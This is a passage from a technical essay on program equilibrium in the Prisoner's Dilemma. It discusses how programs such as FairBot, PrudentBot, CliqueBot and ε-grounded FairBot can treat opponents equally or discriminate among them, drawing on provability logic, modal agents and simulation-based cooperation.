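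Cosmetic edits to an opponent's code, such as changes to variable names, spacing and comments, are the obvious candidates for changes that should not affect whether a program cooperates. Critch (2016) had a similar idea when he described cooperation based on Löb's theorem as more "agnostic of the opponent's implementation" than tests for program equality. Requiring invariance under cosmetic edits rightly excludes CliqueBot, which cooperates only with programs whose source code is identical to its own.

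FairBot fails it too. An opponent might cooperate exactly when its own file has an even number of characters. Adding a space could then turn it from a cooperator into a defector, and FairBot would change its action accordingly. Few people would call that discrimination, since FairBot would be responding to a real change in conduct. An edit that is cosmetic for most programs can change the behaviour of one that reads its own text, so the permitted renamings must preserve behaviour. This leads to the idea of a behavioural program, which treats behaviourally equivalent opponents alike.

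### Swapping cooperation and defection

Neutrality has a clearer starting point, because C and D are fixed options like those in May's theorem. Duclaux and colleagues studied what happens when the two are exchanged. The transpose of a program X, written TX, is X with C and D exchanged everywhere in its source, including in the statements it tries to prove. The transpose of DUPOC, the version of FairBot with a limit on proof length, is CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects.

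The theorem states that transposing both programs transposes both actions. For example, if X and Y play (C, D), then their transposes TX and TY play (D, C).

1. *Proofs.* The programs search for proofs in a version of PA with two extra constants, one for each action. An axiom says that one constant equals 0 and the other equals 1, but leaves open which is which. Exchanging the constants throughout a proof therefore gives a valid proof of the transposed statement. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it, whichever symbols they are, so the new proof is exactly as long as the old one.
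2. *Names.* A statement about a program has to refer to it by a code number. An ordinary numeral contains no action constant, so exchanging the constants would leave it referring to the original program. Duclaux and colleagues instead name X by the smaller of the code numbers of X and TX, together with the two action constants in an order that shows which of the pair is meant. Exchanging the constants then turns the name of X into the name of TX.
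3. *Execution.* The transposed programs go through the same steps as the originals. Where X returns C, TX returns D. Where X searches for a proof of up to k symbols, TX searches for a proof of the transposed statement with the same limit, and by part 1 both searches succeed or both fail.

The theorem links two results that otherwise need separate proofs. Two copies of DUPOC cooperate when k is large enough, so two copies of CUPOD must defect.

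It also implies that a program and its transpose always take opposite actions when they play each other. Suppose X plays a against TX. Transposing both programs turns X into TX and TX back into X, so TX must play the opposite of a against X.

Critch and colleagues had listed the match between DUPOC and CUPOD as an open problem. By the argument above, one of the two programs cooperates and the other defects. DUPOC is unexploitable, so it must be the one that defects. DUPOC therefore gets 3 and CUPOD gets −1. This result holds for every proof limit k that the two programs share, but only for the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues specified. Critch and colleagues had already proved that CUPOD never defects against an opponent that cooperates, which also rules out the case where DUPOC cooperates and CUPOD defects. This property of CUPOD is the transpose of DUPOC's unexploitability.

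### What neutrality between actions requires

The equivariant form of neutrality requires TX to do against TY the opposite of what X does against Y. By the transposition theorem, every program in the language of Duclaux and colleagues meets this requirement, so the condition excludes none of them. The transpose of CliqueBot defects against its own copies and cooperates with everyone else. CupodTrollBot, which defects only against CUPOD, becomes a program that cooperates only with DUPOC. Both transposes still discriminate by the opponent's text, with cooperation and defection swapped.

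The theorem depends on what the language allows programs to test. In this language, a program can check whether its opponent is exactly a given program, and transposition changes the name of that program as the theorem requires. If programs could also test whether the opponent's code number is even, the theorem would fail, because transposing an opponent can change its number from even to odd. Equivariance would then exclude some programs but still allow CliqueBot.

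A strict form of neutrality requires that transposition leave the program's text unchanged, so that X = TX. No program that halts against every opponent can meet this condition. If X = TX, a match between X and TX is a match between two copies of X. The copies would have to take opposite actions, but a deterministic program must return the same output for the same input.

Duclaux and colleagues use an auxiliary program, MirrorBot, to show how the strict condition fails. MirrorBot runs its opponent against MirrorBot and returns the resulting action. Its source contains neither C nor D, so it is its own transpose. When it meets its own copy, each waits for the other's action and neither halts. May's theorem avoids this difficulty because a voting rule can declare a tie when both options have equal support, whereas a program has to output C or D. A program that could randomise might toss a coin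 instead. Two such programs would earn 1 each on average, half what they would get from mutual cooperation, and a coin-tosser would lose 0.5 on average against DefectBot.

A third form is closest to May's formula, in which reversing the votes reverses the result. It requires only that P reverse its action when its opponent is transposed, so that P(TY) is always the opposite of P(Y). For example, P meets this condition if it cooperates with its own exact copy and, against any other opponent Y, runs Y against a copy of Y and returns the same action as Y. Transposing Y reverses its action against its own copy, so P's action is reversed too. P still needs an identity test, because without one it would run forever against its own copy.

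Such a program can also be exploited if opponents can test its text. Suppose P meets the third condition, and let Y be a program that cooperates with TP and defects against every other program, including P. Transposing Y exchanges the two names as well as the two actions, so TY also defects against P. But P takes opposite actions against Y and TY, so it cooperates with one of them and gets −1.

Neutrality between actions is therefore empty, impossible or damaging, depending on the form, and none of the three forms excludes discrimination by text. Neutrality is attractive in elections because the candidates should start with equal claims, but cooperation and defection have different consequences. Duclaux and colleagues point out that the symmetry between the two actions exists only because their programs never refer to payoffs.

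### Neutrality between partners

The options can also be the possible partners. Suppose P can cooperate with only one of two candidates, Y and Z. Its selection rule is neutral between partners if it still selects the same candidate, under its new name, when the candidates are renamed. A rule that selects the first candidate to pass FairBot's test is not neutral if the order of the candidates is arbitrary.

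Ties are a problem here too. If Y and Z are alike in every respect that the rule considers, swapping them leaves the evidence unchanged, but neutrality requires the selection to swap with them. A deterministic rule that selects exactly one candidate cannot meet this requirement, because it makes the same selection whenever the evidence is the same. A neutral rule must therefore be able to accept both, reject both or draw lots.

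In the ordinary program game, each match is separate and P can cooperate with both candidates. Neutrality between partners is then the same requirement as anonymity over programs. Changing only an opponent's name must not change how P treats it. The choice of permitted renamings therefore matters as much for neutrality as it does for anonymity.

### Names in the statement to be proved

A program that never compares texts can still discriminate if the statement it tries to prove names particular programs. FairBot's statement, "my opponent cooperates with me", names no particular program, since "my opponent" and "me" refer to different programs in different matches. But a statement about a group has to specify which programs belong to it.

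The clearest example is a theorem of Critch's on group cooperation. It relies on a lemma by James Payor that can replace Löb's theorem in some arguments:

If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, takes x to be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates. He reads □x → x as saying that the group is trustworthy, in the sense that it will cooperate if it verifies that it will. The lemma's hypothesis then says that the group cooperates if it verifies that it is trustworthy. The proof takes six lines:

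1. ⊢ x → (□x → x). This is a tautology. A group that cooperates is trustworthy in this sense.
2. ⊢ □x → □(□x → x). This follows from line 1 by the rules for provability.
3. ⊢ □(□x → x) → x. This is the hypothesis.
4. ⊢ □x → x. This chains line 2 to line 3, so the group is trustworthy.
5. ⊢ □(□x → x). Line 4 has a proof, and the system can verify this.
6. ⊢ x. This follows from lines 3 and 5.

This proof does not need the extra self-referential sentence used in the usual proof of Löb's theorem. According to *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, this shortens it from 18 lines of logic to about six.

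The same post applies the lemma to three agents, called A₁, A₂ and A₃ here, each with its own proof system that extends PA. Let E be the statement that all three cooperate, and let □ₑX mean that all three systems prove X. Each agent cooperates if its own system proves □ₑE → E, which says that an argument for group cooperation that convinces everyone would be enough to produce it. If all three systems prove this, all three agents cooperate, so

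⊢ □ₑ(□ₑE → E) → E.

This is the hypothesis of Payor's lemma, with E in place of x and □ₑ in place of □. The lemma then gives ⊢ E, so all three cooperate. They do not need the same program text or proof system, so the group is much less brittle than a clique of exact copies.

The group is still defined by a list, because E names A₁, A₂ and A₃. If a fourth agent takes part in the same joint project, the other three cooperate whatever it does, since E does not mention it. The fourth agent can therefore defect and still benefit from their cooperation. A second trio could run the same rule with its own three names in E. The theorem would establish cooperation within each trio but not between them, even though their programs differ only in the names.

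Payor's lemma holds for any statement x, so it does not restrict what the group coordinates on. Let x be the statement that A₁, A₂ and A₃ all defect against A₄, and suppose each of the three defects against A₄ if its system proves □ₑx → x. The same argument then proves that all three will defect, even if A₄ would have cooperated with each of them. Both this boycott and the group's collaboration satisfy equivariance, since a renaming that changes every program and every list leaves the pattern of cooperation intact. Both fail invariance if the permitted renamings include one that changes only a single outsider's or member's name.

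It is not obvious how the group could do without the list. *Comparing Payor & Löb* objects that Critch's strategy is fixed for a known game and needs an existing definition of cooperation. The post identifies no way to generalise the strategy without giving the procedure data on the other agents. A comment on the post adds that a coalition's aims cannot be written into any one agent in advance and have to be negotiated while the coalition forms.

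Two players can avoid the problem. A commenter on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* analysed a program that cooperates if and only if it can prove "if I provably cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Let A stand for "I cooperate" and B for "my opponent cooperates". The rule is then

A ↔ □(□A → B).

This program is unexploitable if the proof system proves only true statements. If the program cooperates, the required proof of □A → B exists. The system can verify that proof, so it can prove A and also that A is provable. Combined with □A → B, this gives a proof of B, so the opponent cooperates too. The rule needs no list because it identifies both players by their roles in the match.

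This suggests a syntactic version of anonymity, in which the statements in a program may refer to "me" and "my opponent" but not to any particular program. The condition would also have to forbid tests of textual equality, because CliqueBot's test, "my opponent's text is identical to mine", uses only these two terms. In the language of Duclaux and colleagues, which has a symbol for equality of programs, a reader could check both requirements by inspecting the source. DUPOC and CUPOD would pass, while CliqueBot and CupodTrollBot would fail. PrudentBot would also fail, because its second test names DefectBot. The condition would therefore exclude a program that can refuse to cooperate with CooperateBot, along with the programs it was meant to exclude.

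### Coordination without shared labels

Research on teams of learning agents has produced a similar invariance requirement. In zero-shot coordination, agents that trained separately have to cooperate the first time they meet. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) formalises a version called the label-free coordination problem, in which the players can agree on a learning algorithm but not on labels for actions and observations.

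In a standard example from earlier work by Hu and colleagues, two players choose among ten levers and receive a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Players with shared labels could agree on one of the nine. Without labels, they cannot tell those nine apart, and if each chooses one of them at random, they match one time in nine. The tenth lever is distinctive, so both can choose it and receive 0.9 for certain.

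The permitted relabellings here are the symmetries of the game, meaning those that leave its payoffs unchanged. The nine equal levers can be exchanged with one another, but not with the tenth. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, exchanging the two players along with their payoffs is a symmetry, but exchanging C and D is not. A label-free approach would therefore require anonymity over positions but not neutrality between actions.

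It can also guide the choice of program. Suppose two authors each choose between FairBot and n versions of CliqueBot that differ only in their spacing. Only identical versions cooperate, so exchanging two of them leaves the payoffs of the program game unchanged. Without shared labels for the versions, the authors would have to choose among them at random, for an expected payoff of 2/n each. If both choose FairBot, each gets 2. Having several versions of FairBot would not lower this payoff, because they all cooperate with one another.

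Treutlein and colleagues found that the label-free approach also has trouble with ties between incompatible options. The existing method, other-play, looks for policies that do well when a randomly chosen symmetry of the game changes the partner's labels. Several policies can be equally good by this standard but fail when players choose different ones. The researchers added a rule for breaking such ties and proved that the resulting method is optimal for the label-free problem. But they concluded that this problem did not capture the aims of zero-shot coordination, because the field had set out to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

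Label-free coordination restricts how authors choose their programs, whereas invariance is a condition on how a finished program treats its opponent. Two authors who share a programming language also share some labels, so both could independently choose the shortest version of CliqueBot, breaking ties alphabetically. Their programs would then cooperate with each other and defect against every program with a different text.

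## Equal treatment of programs that behave alike

Barasz and colleagues define two terms that make equal treatment depend on conduct instead of text:

- Two programs X and Y are behaviourally equivalent if, for every opponent Z, PA proves that X and Y take the same action against Z.
- A program P is behavioural if, for every behaviourally equivalent pair X and Y, PA proves that P takes the same action against X as against Y.

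Requiring programs to be behavioural is an invariance condition. The permitted renamings are those that replace every program with an equivalent one.

Because equivalence must hold against "every opponent", only one of the two rewritings of CliqueBot is equivalent to the original. CliqueBot treats that rewriting, which still compares its opponents with the original's text, worse than an exact copy, so CliqueBot is not behavioural. The rewriting with reordered clauses is not equivalent, so the condition does not require equal treatment for it.

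FairBot treats CooperateBot better than it treats the agent that cooperates only if PA is consistent. This does not break the condition, because programs count as behaviourally equivalent only if PA proves that they always act alike, and PA cannot prove this for these two.

Barasz and colleagues give an example of a program that is equivalent to FairBot but has a different text:

JustBot(X) = C if and only if PA ⊢ [X(FairBot) = C]

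JustBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot uses the same condition, so the two programs always act alike. FairBot has to refer to itself by quining, whereas JustBot can contain a copy of FairBot's text. Suppose an opponent cooperates only with the exact text of FairBot. FairBot gets 2 against it. JustBot also cooperates, because it finds the proof that this opponent cooperates with FairBot, but the opponent defects and JustBot gets −1. No behavioural opponent can exploit JustBot like this, because it would have to treat JustBot as it treats FairBot.

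### Modal agents and rank

Checking the condition directly would require comparing a program's actions across infinitely many pairs of opponents. Barasz and colleagues therefore define a class of programs, the modal agents, that satisfy it by construction. A modal agent chooses its action based only on what PA can prove about how its opponent acts toward it and toward certain simpler agents.

The definition uses formulas built from variables, the usual logical connectives and □. A formula is fully modalised if every variable in it stands inside a □. A program X is a modal agent of rank k if there are modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ of rank lower than k and a fully modalised formula φ such that, for every opponent Z,

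PA ⊢ [X(Z) = C] ↔ φ([Z(X) = C], [Z(Y₁) = C], …, [Z(Yₙ) = C]).

The agents Y₁ to Yₙ are third parties, and an agent of rank 0 has no third parties. In the table, p stands for "the opponent cooperates with me", q for "the opponent cooperates with DefectBot", and ⊤ for a sentence that is always true.

| Agent | Formula φ | Third party | Lowest rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | ⊤ | none | 0 |
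| DefectBot | ⊥ | none | 0 |
| FairBot | □p | none | 0 |
| PrudentBot | □p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬q) | DefectBot | 1 |

The sentence ¬□⊥ expresses the consistency of PA. The last part of PrudentBot's formula therefore means that PA proves "if PA is consistent, the opponent defects against DefectBot", or equivalently, that PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

Third parties must have lower rank to prevent circular definitions, in which two agents are each defined by how opponents treat the other. The boxes ensure that every match between modal agents has an outcome. Without them, one agent could copy its opponent's action (A ↔ B) while the other did the opposite of its opponent's action (B ↔ ¬A), and no pair of actions would satisfy both rules. With boxes, the rules become A ↔ □B and B ↔ ¬□A. These have exactly one outcome, in which the first agent, now FairBot, defects and the second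 cooperates. PA cannot prove that the second agent cooperates, because the proof would establish PA's own consistency.

An agent's formula may also mention the agent's own action. Barasz and colleagues prove that this adds nothing, because an equivalent formula without the self-reference always exists. CIMCIC, a program by Critch and colleagues, shows how the self-reference disappears. Its name stands for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent", and it cooperates if and only if PA proves that implication. With A for "CIMCIC cooperates" and B for "the opponent cooperates", the rule is A ↔ □(A → B). It reduces to FairBot's rule, A ↔ □B, as follows:

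1. If PA proves B, it also proves A → B, so CIMCIC cooperates.
2. If PA proves A → B, CIMCIC cooperates, and PA can verify that it does. PA therefore proves A, and with A → B it proves B.

The rule A ↔ □(□A → B), which uses "me" and "my opponent" in place of a list of group members, reduces to □B in the same way. These three programs search for different proofs, but as modal agents they have the same formula.

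### Why modal agents are behavioural

Theorem 4.8 of Barasz and colleagues states that every modal agent is behavioural. Suppose X is a modal agent with formula φ, and Y and Z are behaviourally equivalent opponents, which need not be modal agents. PA proves that Y and Z take the same action against X and against each third party in φ. Replacing a sentence inside a modal formula with one that PA proves equivalent does not change the formula's truth value. φ therefore has the same truth value for Y as for Z, so X takes the same action against both.

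Corollary 4.9 follows at once. CliqueBot is not behavioural, so it cannot be a modal agent.

The corollary covers only CliqueBot, but the same condition excludes every marker, approved list and similarity test. The argument resembles the proof of Rice's theorem. Let P be any program that uses no randomness, halts on every text, cooperates with some program A and defects against some program B. Quining makes it possible to write a program E that first computes what P does against E. If P cooperates with E, then E acts exactly as B would against every opponent, and if P defects, E acts exactly as A would.

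If P cooperates with E, then E is behaviourally equivalent to B, but P defects against B. If P defects against E, then E is behaviourally equivalent to A, but P cooperates with A. In both cases P treats two equivalent programs differently, so it is not behavioural.

A text test always halts, so it fails the condition unless it gives every opponent the same answer. The same argument applies to DUPOC, the version of FairBot with a limit on proof length. Of the versions of FairBot discussed so far, only the idealised one, which has no limit on proof length, meets the condition exactly.

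### Two FairBots with different texts

The condition has a gap that affects FairBot. Let FairBot₂ be FairBot₁ with a comment added. Each searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates with a program that has FairBot's own text, comment included if there is one. Against an opponent that cooperates only with the exact text of FairBot₁, FairBot₁ cooperates and FairBot₂ defects. A reader would call them the same program, but they are not behaviourally equivalent, so the condition allows a behavioural program to treat them differently.

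Modal agents do not use this freedom. By Theorem 4.7, the action of one modal agent against another depends only on their formulas, including those of the third parties that the formulas mention. The proof has four steps:

1. Write X's action against Y as X's formula applied to Y's actions.
2. Replace Y's action against X with Y's own formula. The sentence X(Y) = C now stands on both sides of the equation, but on the right only inside boxes.
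3. The other terms describe matches against agents of lower rank. By induction on rank, a formula without variables already describes each of those matches.
4. A theorem of provability logic guarantees that an equation of this kind has a solution in which X(Y) = C no longer appears, and that PA proves any two solutions equivalent.

For two FairBots, the equation is A ↔ □□A. Substituting ⊤ for A solves it, so both cooperate. Substituting ⊥, meaning defection, solves it only if PA proves ¬□□⊥. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove this, because it would then also prove its own consistency. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only solution.

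For FairBot against DefectBot, the equation is A ↔ □⊥, so FairBot cooperates only if PA is inconsistent. This calculation doesn't use the programs' texts. An algorithm can evaluate any such formula, and two of the paper's authors wrote a program that checked its results this way.

### Simulating the opponent

A program can also respond to conduct by running its opponent's code. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed the ε-grounded FairBot, where ε is a small probability:

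```
ε-grounded FairBot(Y):
    with probability ε:
        return C
    otherwise:
        return Y(this program)
```

He compares it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The random exit corresponds to the first round.

When two of these programs play each other, each simulation starts another unless the random exit stops it. The probability that the chain continues beyond n levels is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. They run (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, or 19 if ε is 0.05. They also halt if only one of them has a random exit. For example, MirrorBot, which copies its opponent without any exit, never halts against its own copy but does halt against an ε-grounded FairBot.

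Let c be the probability that an ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with its own copy. It cooperates with probability ε straight away and otherwise does what the copy does, so

c = ε + (1 − ε)c,

which gives c = 1. Every chain ends in C, and each level above copies it. Both players get 2.

Against DefectBot, the program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise copies the defection. Its expected payoff is −ε and DefectBot's is 3ε, or −0.05 and 0.15 when ε is 0.05. The program is therefore slightly exploitable, unlike FairBot. A smaller ε reduces the expected loss but requires more simulations. When ε is 0.01, the expected loss falls to 0.01, but the average number of simulations against a copy rises to 99.

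Two ε-grounded FairBots still form a program equilibrium if ε is not too large. An opponent that cooperates with probability q faces cooperation with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, so it expects

3(ε + (1 − ε)q) − q = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q.

If ε is at most 2/3, this never decreases as q rises, and full cooperation is a best response. Oesterheld gives the same bound.

The ε-grounded FairBot reads Y's code only to run it, so any two opponents that act alike toward it get the same treatment. The argument against text tests does not apply to it because it is not guaranteed to halt on every text. If an opponent runs forever, the FairBot may too. It also works against programs that are hard to prove anything about. Cooper and colleagues give large neural networks as an example.

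Filan thought the long exchange of simulations was wasteful, because two FairBots need only one proof, and its length does not depend on ε. Oesterheld replied that a compiler could recognise the pattern and draw the number of simulation levels at random without running them.

### More than one simulation

The ε-grounded FairBot uses a single simulated action. That is enough to imitate tit for tat, but a strategy that defects forever after any defection needs a longer history. A three-player game causes a similar problem. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each simulation can start two more. Cooper and colleagues show that, for ε below one half, the programs halt with probability at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 5% when ε is 0.05.

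Simulating one randomly chosen player avoids the explosion and works in some games, including a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where defecting punishes everyone. It fails in games where punishment must target the right player. In one example, player 1 can punish only by moving 3 units from player 2 to player 3 or vice versa. If player 1 simulates player 2 and finds a defection, it cannot tell whether player 2 was punishing an earlier defection by player 3.

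Cooper and colleagues solve the halting problem by controlling the random numbers that simulated programs receive. Each program gets a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 and proceeds as follows:

1. It counts the entries before the first one below ε. Call this number T.
2. If T is 0, it acts without simulating anyone.
3. Otherwise, it runs all the programs, including itself, on shortened versions of the sequence, with between one and T entries removed from the front.
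4. It treats the simulated actions as the history of a repeated game and chooses its own action accordingly.

All the simulations stop at the same low entry, so they are never more than T levels deep. The programs in effect play an imaginary repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. Only the last round is real, and no program can determine whether it is in that round. The number of simulations still grows exponentially with T, but most are duplicates. If the programs store and reuse results, the expected running time is finite.

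### The cost in lost equilibria

The payoffs these programs can sustain in equilibrium depend on whether they all receive the same random sequence. If they do, Cooper and colleagues prove nearly all of the folk theorem that holds for text tests. For any payoffs that the players can produce, even with coordinated random choices, there is a program equilibrium that yields them, provided each player gets strictly more than the minimax value. In this setting, requiring equal treatment of programs that behave alike rules out almost none of the equilibrium payoffs that text tests allow.

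The players have to coordinate on the same random source and the same ε for their programs to play the imaginary repeated game together. Programs with different values of ε still halt, but the theorem no longer describes their payoffs. The equilibria in the proof also punish programs for using private randomness, which Filan thought would be hard for players to agree on.

The players may be able to create a shared sequence themselves. Each could include a random string of bits in their submitted program, and the programs could combine the strings to seed a random-number generator. No player could bias the result alone. But a finite string limits the length of the imaginary game, and a program that detected the last possible round could defect safely.

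Without a shared sequence, the programs cannot coordinate their punishments. Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates who have 30 pieces of gold. Each pirate cooperates, defects or hires a lawyer:

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If two or more hire a lawyer, each of the three gets 9 whatever the third does.
- Otherwise, if anyone defects, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each, or a single defector gets 14, and everyone else gets 0.
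- If nobody defects and one pirate hires a lawyer, that pirate gets 9 and the others get 10.

Pirates 2 and 3 can deter pirate 1 from defecting only if they both hire a lawyer at the same time. Defecting in return does not work, because pirate 1 comes first in the order and still gets 14. With a shared sequence, pirates 2 and 3 detect the defection together, and pirate 1 gets 9 instead of 10.

Suppose instead that each program has its own random sequence, and that pirate 1 submits a program that defects with probability 3/4. This program can make all its simulated actions in one set of simulations agree by using the same random number throughout that set. Each of the other programs then observes either constant cooperation or constant defection, and detects the defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other. Pirate 1's expected payoff is 10.75 if both respond to detection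 by hiring a lawyer, and about 10.66 if both respond by defecting. Both exceed 10, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium for these programs.

Cooper and colleagues then ask whether any other program based on simulation could do better. They call a program simulationist if it uses the submitted programs' code only to run it, and only against submitted programs or other simulationist programs. The restriction on test opponents prevents a program from testing its opponent's text indirectly. Suppose P runs its opponent against T, a program that cooperates only with opponents whose source code matches one exact text. An ε-grounded FairBot with that source code always cooperates with T. If its spacing is changed, T defects against it, so it mostly defects against T. P could then treat the two versions differently without reading their code. The definition of modal agents has the same safeguard,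 since it requires the third parties to be modal agents too.

Simulationist programs cannot sustain full cooperation among the pirates without shared randomness, assuming that programs do not use running forever as a threat. The proof assigns each program a time step, which is the greatest depth of its simulations in a given run. A program can detect only deviations at earlier time steps than its own.

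Let t be the latest time step that pirate 1's program reaches or passes with probability at least 3/4, and suppose pirate 1 defects from t onward. To make this unprofitable, pirate 2's program must reach step t + 1 with probability at least 3/4. But pirate 2 could then defect from step t + 1 onward, and deterring that would require pirate 1's program to reach step t + 2 with probability at least 3/4, which contradicts the choice of t. The two programs therefore cannot both deter defection, since each would have to reach a later step than the other.

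Comparing programs' texts avoids this difficulty, because every program detects a changed text with certainty. The pirate game therefore has a cooperative program equilibrium based on comparing texts but none based on simulation with private randomness.

The loss does not arise in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players' actions, because it then doesn't matter whether punishments coincide. Cooper and colleagues prove that in these games, private randomness is enough to reach all payoffs that the players can produce independently and that give each player more than their minimax value. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here is such a game, since cooperating always lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and raises the opponent's by 3. Simulating programs, like text tests, can therefore sustain unequal outcomes as well as mutual cooperation.

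Two-player games can still cause trouble. For example, suppose player 1 has 3 dollars and can keep them or send them to player 2. If sent, the money doubles to 6, and player 2 either keeps it all or returns 4. Player 1's program simulates player 2's once and sends the money only if the simulation returns 4. If player 2's program keeps everything with probability q, its expected payoff is (1 − q)(2 + 4q). At q = 1/4 this is 2.25, more than the 2 it would get by always returning 4.

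Two independent simulations remove the gain, because player 2 then expects (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is never more than 2. The programs of Cooper and colleagues cannot run independent simulations in general, since doing so on both sides reintroduces the halting problem. Independent simulations work here because player 2's program can return the 4 dollars without simulating anyone. How much simulationist programs can achieve in two-player games is still open.

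### Whether proofs and simulations are compatible

Programmers who work independently might choose different methods, so their programs also need to cooperate with programs that use other methods. Oesterheld (2022) examined four programs: FairBot, CIMCIC, the ε-grounded FairBot and a modified PrudentBot. He found that every pair, including two copies of the same program, cooperates and forms a program equilibrium, under conditions on ε and on PrudentBot's second test.

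For FairBot against the ε-grounded FairBot, let P be the sentence "the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot". The proof combines two facts about the code:

1. If PA proves P, FairBot cooperates.
2. If FairBot cooperates, P is true. The ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates through its random exit or copies FairBot's cooperation.

PA can verify both, so it proves □P → P. Löb's theorem then gives P, and both programs cooperate. CIMCIC looks for a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. In this match, that proof follows directly from the ε-grounded FairBot's code, so CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem.

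The original PrudentBot requires proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. The ε-grounded FairBot does so only with probability 1 − ε, so the original PrudentBot would always defect against it. Oesterheld's version therefore requires a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. It cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot if θ is at most 1 − ε, for example if θ is 0.95 and ε is 0.05. If θ is higher and PA+1 is consistent, this PrudentBot defects and gets 3ε on average, while the ε-grounded FairBot gets −ε.

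The full result therefore requires 0 < ε ≤ 2/3 and θ ≤ 1 − ε. It also assumes no limit on proof length. Oesterheld treats the randomness as an endless string of input bits so that PA can reason about a random program. With ε = 1/2ⁿ, the program takes its random exit when the first n bits are all 0, and the proofs only need to handle separately the case where they are all 0 and the case where they are not.

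The four programs can cooperate even if they differ in text and in how they predict an opponent. This depends on the Prisoner's Dilemma having one outcome that all four aim for. Barasz and colleagues point out that in other games the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot may face several acceptable outcomes, and their proofs about each other do not determine which one to choose.

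## Discrimination through conduct toward third parties

The equal-treatment condition covers only behaviourally equivalent opponents, so a behavioural program may treat two opponents differently if they act differently in even one match, including a match that does not involve the program itself. PrudentBot relies on such a match when it tests how its opponent would act against DefectBot. That test has a sensible purpose, but the definition of a modal agent also allows tests that have none.

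### Any difference in conduct can become a criterion

Barasz and colleagues state that any two modal agents X and Y either take the same action against every modal agent or can be separated, meaning that some modal agent Z cooperates with X and defects against Y. They give no proof, but one follows. Suppose X cooperates with some modal agent W and Y defects against W.

1. *The match reduces to a sentence about provability.* By Theorem 4.7, PA proves that "X cooperates with W" is equivalent to a modal formula without variables. A standard result of provability logic turns any such formula into a combination of ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on, joined by "and", "or" and "not".
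2. *A strong enough system settles the sentence.* Let n be the largest number of boxes in front of any ⊥ in that combination. PA+n has an axiom that denies □…□⊥ with n boxes, and the denial of every shorter string follows from it. PA+n therefore settles each part of the combination and proves that X cooperates with W.
3. *Z searches for that proof.* Let Z cooperate with an opponent V if and only if PA+n proves that V cooperates with W. Then Z cooperates with X. If PA+n proves only true statements, it does not prove that Y cooperates with W, so Z defects against Y.

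If X is the one that defects against W, Z searches for a proof of defection instead. In both cases Z is a modal agent whose only third party is W, so Z is behavioural.

A program can use its opponent's play against DefectBot to favour either CooperateBot, which cooperates with DefectBot, or FairBot, which defects. If the program searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot, it favours CooperateBot. If it instead searches in PA+1 for a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, which is PrudentBot's second test, it favours FairBot.

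The separation result blocked an attempt to show that PrudentBot is in some sense the best program. No program X can earn the most against every opponent, because some opponent cooperates with everyone except X. That opponent checks for X's text, so it is not a modal agent. But if two modal agents X and Y differ in any match against a modal agent, then by the separation result there is a modal agent that favours Y over X. A closing comment on *Modal combat*, an article on Arbital, a reference site for mathematics and AI alignment, concludes that the evidence points away from any deeply useful notion of optimality for such programs.

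### Choosing favourites from a list

The same argument gives a stronger result, which Barasz and colleagues do not state. Given a finite list of modal agents in which every two act differently against at least one modal agent, for any subset of the list there is a modal agent that cooperates with the programs in that subset and defects against the rest of the list.

To build a program Z that cooperates with the favoured programs on a list and defects against the others, first choose test opponents so that no two programs on the list take the same actions against all of them. A list of m programs needs at most m − 1 tests, because each new test can split a group that the earlier tests left together. Then choose n large enough for PA+n to prove every action in these matches, and record each program's actions. Z cooperates with V if and only if PA+n proves that V's actions match the record of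 some favoured program. Z therefore cooperates with every favoured program. It defects against every other program on the list, because that program differs from each favoured program in at least one match, and PA+n does not prove the false statement that they agree there.

Three tests are enough to tell apart the four programs introduced at the start:

| | Against DefectBot | Against CooperateBot | Against FairBot |
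|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C | C | C |
| FairBot | D | C | C |
| PrudentBot | D | D | C |
| DefectBot | D | D | D |

PA+2 proves all twelve entries, so for each of the 16 possible subsets there is a modal agent that cooperates with exactly the programs in that subset. One of these agents cooperates with FairBot and DefectBot and defects against CooperateBot and PrudentBot. It earns 2 from FairBot, −1 from DefectBot, 3 from CooperateBot and 0 from PrudentBot. There is no obvious reason for this preference, yet the agent meets the equal-treatment condition exactly.

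Such a program also discriminates more reliably than a list of approved texts. A favoured modal agent stays favoured if its author changes the spacing or adds a comment, because its actions against other modal agents depend only on the formulas involved. For the same reason, rewriting a disfavoured program's file without changing its formula does not make it favoured. The equal-treatment condition rules out the text test, which made cliques brittle, but still allows cliques defined by conduct, which are sturdier.

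The author could also add FairBot's test, so that the program cooperates only with favoured opponents that provably cooperate with it. This makes the program unexploitable, but it may not cooperate with a copy of itself, since nothing in the construction ensures that it passes its own test.

### TrollBot and JustBot

TrollBot is the standard example of a perverse test. It cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot:

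TrollBot(X) = C if and only if PA ⊢ [X(DefectBot) = C].

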